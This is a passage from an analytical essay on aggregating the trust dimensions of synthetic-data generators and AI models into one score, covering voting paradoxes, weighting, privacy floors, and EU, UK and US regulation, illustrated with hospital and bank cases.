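Majority voting satisfies the third condition, since it compares two models by counting the dimensions on which each is better. But its results can form a cycle. On formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length, so no ranking of the three agrees with all these results. People's priorities may also form a cycle. In the prison case, majorities in the survey by Bosri and colleagues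 put security above fairness, fairness above privacy and privacy above security. The last majority was only 51%, and different people answered that question, so this cycle may be due to chance.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how much irrelevant changes can alter the final ranking in eleven benchmarks that combine ranks and seven that average scores. In both types, the ranking was more sensitive to such changes when model rankings differed more between tasks. For example, adding random errors to a task's answer key can change a ranking based on average scores, because it shrinks the score differences between models on that task and so reduces the task's influence, even if the models' order on it stays the same. Model rankings often differ sharply between trust dimensions, so an index that combines these dimensions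 is likely to be among the less stable ones.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real rankings are often more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues apply a result that the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948. Applied to models, it shows that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the number of measures is odd and the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure has one best point and gets steadily worse in both directions. Versions of one generator that differ only in their privacy noise may nearly fit this pattern. Privacy is best at one end, fidelity is usually best at the other, and each remaining dimension may have a single best level of noise. When Gordienko and colleagues tested many combinations of language models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases. For one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, which conflict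 more, it did so in 81%.

Even without a full ranking, one model may beat each of the others. If none does, Gordienko and colleagues recommend shortlisting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Among the five intensive-care versions shown earlier, Version 1 beats each of the others on at least three of the five dimensions, which supports choosing it for a hospital with balanced priorities. But majority voting counts a small advantage as much as a large one, so a model could also win by being slightly better on three dimensions despite being far worse on the other two.

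### Making a single score more reliable

On a fixed scale, adding a new model cannot reverse the order of existing ones, because each model's score depends only on its own measurements. A hospital could measure privacy by the share of records that an attacker identifies, and utility as a percentage of what a classifier trained on real data achieves. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, since such scores contain more information than ranks. But the hospital still has to decide which measurements count as 0 and 1, and in the example of X, Y and Z, that choice alone changed the winner. Fixing these points before seeing the results is safer, because nobody can then choose them to favour a particular model.

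The OECD also recommends recalculating an index with different weights, scales, formulas and sets of indicators, then reporting the range of ranks for each candidate. In its technology example, Finland came first with all five weighting methods, but Norway ranged from fifth to sixteenth. A reader who saw only Norway's rank with equal weights, twelfth, would not know how much it depended on the choice of weights. Deniz and colleagues similarly tried 10,000 random sets of weights on language models. Random weights show how stable a result is, but they treat extreme priorities as just as plausible as moderate ones, so a model that comes first with 80% of the weight sets does not have an 80% chance of being right for a given user.

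Chance in the measurements needs a separate test. Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from their test questions and recalculated the rankings by accuracy, speed and length. Where majority voting had given a consistent ranking, the original winner beat every other model in 87% of the samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%.

The most informative option is to publish all five scores and the measurements behind them. The OECD warns that a single index can disguise serious failings on one dimension. Five scores based on ranks would still hide the size of the differences, so a hospital's patients also need to know, for example, how many records an attacker identified. The publisher also does not have to rank every pair of models. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that established ways of comparing optimisation programs usually aim for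 one complete ranking despite Arrow's theorem. A partial ranking could leave two models unordered when each is better on some dimensions.

Supporters of single scores reply that a summary attracts more attention than a long table. According to the OECD handbook, critics mainly object that the weights are arbitrary. The handbook does not settle the dispute, but it argues that an index can be valid without an objective way to set its weights if the whole process is open. Publishing five scores doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because a hospital that releases one synthetic table still has to decide how much privacy to give up for utility. If the hospital states its weights, patients can at least see what it decided and object.

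## Whether one trust profile can serve every context

Even if every organisation publishes its weights, a hospital and a bank may choose different ones, and so may two hospitals. A regulator could instead require everyone to use the same trust profile. That would have advantages, but weights that suit one use can lead to a bad choice in another.

### The case for a single profile

Common weights would make results easier to compare, provided that the measures and scales were also the same. Suppose two companies each sell a synthetic dataset with a trustworthiness index of 0.7, but one gave privacy half of the weight and the other gave it a tenth. A buyer cannot tell from the index which dataset is better for any purpose.

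A single profile would also stop companies from choosing weights that make their own products look best. In the IBM audit of intensive-care data, a seller free to pick a profile could have advertised any of five versions as the winner. A seller whose model is best on only one dimension can always rank first by giving that dimension all the weight. But a regulator could also prevent this by having someone independent approve each profile before anyone sees the results.

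Letting each hospital choose its own weights may also give patients weaker protection at hospitals that have too few records or too little computing power to combine privacy with accuracy. Patients seldom help choose the weights, and few can switch to a hospital with better ones.

However, equal weights do not guarantee equal protection. If utility and privacy have equal weights in a geometric mean, a model that scores 0.9 for utility and 0.1 for privacy ties with one that scores 0.3 on both. Two hospitals following the same profile could release these two models and give their patients very different levels of privacy. A minimum privacy score would protect patients more reliably than a common weight.

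Developers of general-purpose models have a more practical reason to use one profile. A company that spends months training a language model cannot repeat the work for every customer. VaultGemma, for example, has the same privacy budget whether a customer uses it to write advertisements or to summarise medical notes. Its developers had to choose one compromise for every use, at least for qualities that customers cannot change afterwards. Other developers can still choose different compromises, and a hospital and an advertising agency can still give different importance to each quality when they judge the finished model.

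### What changes between contexts

The same measured privacy leak can do very different amounts of harm. A privacy budget of 1 gives the same guarantee whether a record shows an HIV diagnosis or a preferred brand of coffee. *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, points out that differential privacy may measure how likely identification is but not how sensitive it would be.

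Supporters of a single profile could reply that auditors can account for different contexts by adjusting the scores instead of the weights. If exposing a patient does ten times as much harm as exposing a coffee drinker, an auditor could count each exposed patient ten times and keep the same privacy weight. In a weighted sum, this has exactly the same effect as multiplying the weight by ten, so the profile would in effect still vary by context. In a geometric mean like IBM's, multiplying every candidate's privacy score by ten would not change the ranking, so the auditor would have to change the weight instead.

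The people who bear the harm also differ between contexts. When a hospital publishes synthetic records, its past patients bear the risk, while the benefits go mostly to future patients. When a bank screens for fraud, its customers benefit from the fraud it stops but suffer when it blocks their cards by mistake, and these mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Public opinion also varies with the use. In the survey by Bosri and colleagues, most respondents put fairness above privacy in hiring but not for mortgages.

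Legal duties can differ even within one bank. The EU AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, which brings extra duties, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Insurers have no such exception, and under draft EU guidelines a system that prices life or health insurance stays high-risk even if it can also help detect fraud, as the law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* explains.

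Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) give the best-known philosophical account of why privacy depends on context. They define privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than as secrecy or control over information. These norms cover whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not an employer.

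Such norms can be outdated or unjust, and a new practice such as publishing synthetic records may have none. Nissenbaum therefore favours established norms by default but allows a new flow of information to replace them if it better serves the purposes of the setting. Publishing synthetic patient records might pass this test, since medicine depends on research. But the theory does not specify how much weight privacy should get. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) proposes using the norms of the context to guide the choice of ε, but someone must still choose the value.

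Contextual integrity is also a weaker argument than it may seem for letting each organisation choose its own profile. Its contexts are broad areas of life such as medicine, banking and education, not individual organisations. It therefore allows a single profile shared by all hospitals that publish patient records, which would keep most of the benefits of comparison.

### Patient records and fraud data

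A hospital that publishes synthetic patient records and a bank that keeps synthetic card transactions for its own fraud team could use the same kind of generator, but applying Nissenbaum's five questions reveals many differences between the two cases.

| | Patient records | Fraud data |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the real records describe | Patients | Cardholders |
| Who provides the synthetic data | The hospital | The bank's data team |
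| Who receives it | Anyone | The bank's fraud analysts |
| Kind of information | Diagnoses, treatments, deaths | Purchases, amounts, places |
| Terms | None that the hospital can enforce | Confidentiality, logged access, use against fraud only |

The hospital cannot recall a table once people have downloaded it, so the table has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. The bank can delete its table or restrict access to it. Its staff may also be entitled to see real transactions, in which case they would learn little new from the synthetic ones.

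The bank still needs some privacy protection. Chung and colleagues distinguish attackers who have only the released data, those who also have similar outside data, and those who hold part of the training data. The last group is the most dangerous, and a dishonest bank employee could belong to it. The bank therefore faces fewer possible attackers than the hospital, but some may be better informed than most of the hospital's. The risk also changes if the bank releases something else, such as a classifier trained on the synthetic data, because this allows other attacks.

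The other dimensions also differ. The hospital does not know what researchers will study, so it needs high fidelity across the whole table and for every group of patients. The bank has one task and needs only the fidelity that helps it detect fraud. Robustness to altered inputs is vital for the bank because criminals change their behaviour to avoid detection, but a medical research table often has no such opponent. For the hospital, fairness mainly means equal fidelity across groups, since researchers may want to study unequal treatment. For the bank, it mainly means parity, so that honest customers in one group do not have their cards blocked more often than those in another.

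The next table shows invented profiles that follow this reasoning. The last two columns give scores for two invented generators, P, which is more private, and U, which is more useful. Each generator has the same scores in both uses, so that only the weights differ.

| Dimension | Hospital's weight | Bank's weight | P | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 25% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Utility | 10% | 35% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
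| Privacy | 40% | 15% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Fairness | 20% | 15% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Robustness | 5% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With IBM's formula, the hospital should choose P, which scores 0.75 against 0.60 for U, and the bank should choose U, which scores 0.74 against 0.63 for P. A single profile would lead both to the same choice. With equal weights, that choice is U, and the hospital would publish data with a privacy score of 0.4. With the average of the two profiles, it is P, and the bank would catch less fraud in exchange for protection it may not need.

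Both choices hold for a range of weights. If the other four weights stay in the same proportions to one another, the hospital should choose P as long as privacy has more than about 17% of the total weight, and the bank should choose U as long as privacy has less than about 28%.

They might also disagree about which dimensions matter at all. Belgodere and colleagues list the safeguards each of their datasets needs: privacy, robustness and fairness by ethnicity for intensive-care records, but only privacy for card fraud. Leaving out robustness is hard to justify when criminals try to evade the classifier, and leaving out fairness ignores the customers whose cards the bank blocks by mistake. When each use has its own profile, people can wrongly omit safeguards like these.

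### Values without a common unit

Some philosophers doubt that numbers can capture such choices. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued for value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine human values, that they can conflict, and that no single measure settles every conflict between them. On this view, privacy is valuable for more than its contribution to some further good, such as happiness, that fairness and useful research also produce.

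Joseph Raz made part of the idea more precise in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The sign of incommensurability is that one option can be improved slightly without becoming better than the other. Suppose a hospital committee cannot decide between a detailed table and a safer one, and someone then finds a way to make the detailed table slightly more private. If the two tables had been equally good, this improvement would settle the matter, but the committee may well remain undecided.

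A range of weights can represent this hesitation, but a single set cannot, because it either ranks one table higher or makes them tie, and improving any score that carries weight breaks the tie. Suppose the detailed table scores 0.80 for utility and 0.50 for privacy, and the safer one scores 0.60 and 0.70. The detailed table has the higher weighted average if utility gets more than 50% of the weight. If its privacy score rises to 0.52, that threshold falls to about 47%. A committee that considers any utility weight from 40% to 60% reasonable is therefore undecided both before and after the improvement. But the improved table scores higher than the original at every weight in that range, so the committee can still rule out some options.

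Incommensurable options may also be comparable in a looser sense. Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. People facing such options can still choose for good reasons and commit to one.

These arguments count against treating exact weights as measurements of what privacy is worth. Weights can still record a decision, because a hospital that releases one table has to settle on some balance. These arguments alone do not rule out universal weights either. A regulator could impose one profile without believing it is the only reasonable one, as governments do with speed limits. Differences between contexts in the harm, who bears it and the law are stronger reasons to reject a universal profile.

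Raz also argued that refusing certain trades can be part of what a relationship is. Someone who would give up a friend for money does not fully have a friend. Medical confidentiality may be similar, since a doctor who would reveal a diagnosis for a high enough price is not keeping it confidential. Patients accept small risks, such as a hospital storing their records on a computer, but they may refuse a serious risk no matter how much useful research it would allow. A positive weight on privacy cannot represent that refusal, because it always implies some rate of exchange.

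### Common floors with local weights

A floor, meaning a minimum score that no gain elsewhere can offset, can express such a refusal. An auditor first rejects every model that falls below any floor, then ranks the rest by weights chosen for each use. This offers much of what supporters of a single profile want, since it would guarantee people with no say a minimum level of protection and stop companies from using weights to hide a serious failure.

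Choosing a common floor raises some of the same problems as choosing common weights. In the example of P and U, a privacy floor of 0.5 for everyone would rule out U even for the bank. A floor of 0.3 would rule out neither generator, so the privacy of the hospital's patients would depend on the weights the hospital chose. A floor that applies everywhere has to be low enough for the uses in which exposure does the least harm, and sectors where it does more harm need higher floors. Regulators could set a higher floor for all public releases of patient records, for example.

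A floor can also pass one model and fail another that is nearly identical. If the floor is 0.50, a model that scores 0.51 passes and one that scores 0.49 fails, even though the difference may be measurement noise. An organisation can reduce this problem by requiring a margin above the floor, as Hod and Canetti did when they tightened one limit for Israel's birth records.

A floor gives an organisation no reason to do better than the minimum. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's idea of acceptable remaining risk with the principle from safety regulation that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, a hospital that meets its privacy floor would still have to switch generators if another exposed half as many patients at little extra cost. Local weights can provide a similar incentive if privacy is weighted heavily enough.

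Sometimes no model can meet every floor. Suppose the company in the earlier hiring example insists on a gap of at most 5 points between the groups' hiring rates and a distance of at most 0.10 from the real table. If the groups keep their sizes, reducing the gap from 30 points to 5 requires a distance of at least 0.125, so no generator can meet both demands, however much data the company collects. The company can work this out before training anything, and it has to relax one of the demands.

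When floors conflict for other reasons, an organisation can look for more records or a better method. It can also release less, as the Israeli health ministry did. Or it can change the recipients instead of the model. For instance, if the hospital let approved researchers use a detailed table on its own computers, it could justify a lower privacy floor than for a table that anyone can download.

If none of this works, the organisation must lower a floor or release nothing. Lowering it may be right, because withholding data also harms people, such as patients with a rare disease that nobody can study. But a floor means little if the team that failed to meet it can lower it alone, so someone with independent authority should approve the change and publish the reason. The organisation cannot lower floors set by law. The ICO tells organisations to be ready to halt deployment if they cannot find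 a balance that complies with data protection law. The German engineering association VDE notes that the EU AI Act bars companies from putting a high-risk system on the market if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

### What the rules require

None of the main official rules sets universal weights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) combines fixed requirements with duties that depend on context. An organisation always needs a legal basis for using personal data, and health records need a further justification. But the security measures it must take depend on the risk and on the nature, context and purposes of the use. Training a generator on patient records counts as using personal data. The resulting synthetic table falls outside the GDPR only if nobody could identify a real patient from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. That is harder to show for a public download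 than for a table kept in a secure system.

The GDPR may soon change. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). At that point, the governments still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

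The EU AI Act deals with trade-offs more directly, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. From then on, providers of these systems must consider how the Act's requirements affect one another and balance them appropriately, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 9*. They must also test each system against measures and thresholds set in advance to suit its intended purpose.

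A hospital that only publishes a synthetic table is unlikely to have these duties, but a company that trains a diagnostic device on the table probably does. The bank's fraud detector falls under the exception, so the bank would have to follow the GDPR but not the high-risk rules. This lighter legal category doesn't mean that the detector's mistakes matter less to the customers they affect.

The 2026 amendment also affects the balance between privacy and fairness by allowing organisations, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as records of ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The exception covers the bank's fraud detector as well as high-risk systems, but the amendment does not oblige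 the bank to look for bias.

The quality of synthetic data for small groups therefore helps determine whether an organisation may use real records. If the noise added for strict privacy nearly removes a small ethnic group from the bank's synthetic table, as DP-TVAE did with high earners, the bank cannot use the table to check whether its false alarms fall unfairly on that group. This strengthens its legal case for using its customers' real data. Stricter privacy in the synthetic table could thus lead to more use of real sensitive records.

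In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including privacy, fairness and reliability. NIST expects trade-offs between these characteristics, accepts that the importance of each varies with the setting, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. But it advises organisations to stop developing or using a system that poses unacceptable risks until they can manage those risks.

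UK guidance is the most detailed on how to make the decision. The ICO treats the right balance as a matter of judgement that depends on the sector, the social setting and the effects on people. It accepts mathematical methods for minimising trade-offs but wants organisations to add a broader assessment, because privacy and fairness are hard to quantify meaningfully. An organisation that cannot quantify a value still has to justify its choice. If it cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk to people, it must consult the ICO before it starts using the data.

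### Who should answer for the choice

Under data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, usually the hospital or the bank, is responsible for complying with the law. The ICO says senior managers cannot leave these issues to data scientists or engineers, and it recommends an independent approval process for the final decision. A hospital that buys a generator is still responsible, so it should evaluate the product's trade-offs itself and choose another product if it cannot tell whether using this one would be lawful.

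For a general-purpose model, it is reasonable to hold each party responsible for what it can change. The developer should answer for the privacy budget it used in training, and a hospital that uses the model should answer for deciding that it was good enough for medical notes. The hospital can judge this well only if the developer tells it enough about the model. Under the amended AI Act, if one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original company must disclose the system's known limitations and failures, unless it had clearly ruled out that use.

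The people whose records train the generator should also have a say. The ICO expects organisations to seek and document the views of these people or their representatives, unless there is a good reason not to, such as a threat to security. The ICO's *Data protection by design* also suggests asking civil society groups, regulators and experts about possible trade-offs. A hospital could ask a patient group to comment on its floors before training, while they are still easy to change.

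The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what providers of high-risk systems must document, including what the system optimises for, any trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements, and how accurate the system is for particular groups. The ICO also wants the reasons for adopting or rejecting technical methods and for putting one value before another. Combining these demands with the problems that weights and floors raise gives a fuller record:

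- the purpose of the data, who will receive them and on what terms;
- the floors, weights and scales, with proof that the organisation set them before it saw the results;
- the alternatives it rejected, including better methods and smaller releases;
- the measurements behind each score, for each group as well as overall;
- the names of those who approved the decision, and any objections from the people it affects;
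- the events that would reopen the decision.

The AI Act's documentation is mainly for regulators and official assessors, so patients may never see it. A hospital that publishes a synthetic table can publish most of this record with it, leaving out any measurements that would reveal something about a patient. The bank has a better reason to keep the record secret, because criminals could learn from the details of its tests, but it can still show the full record to its regulator.

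The ICO wants organisations to review their trade-offs regularly. A new attack, a change in the population or a new recipient could make the old weights unsuitable. If the bank decides to send its synthetic transactions to an outside contractor, it can no longer rely on its own access controls, so it should reconsider the weight on privacy before sending them.
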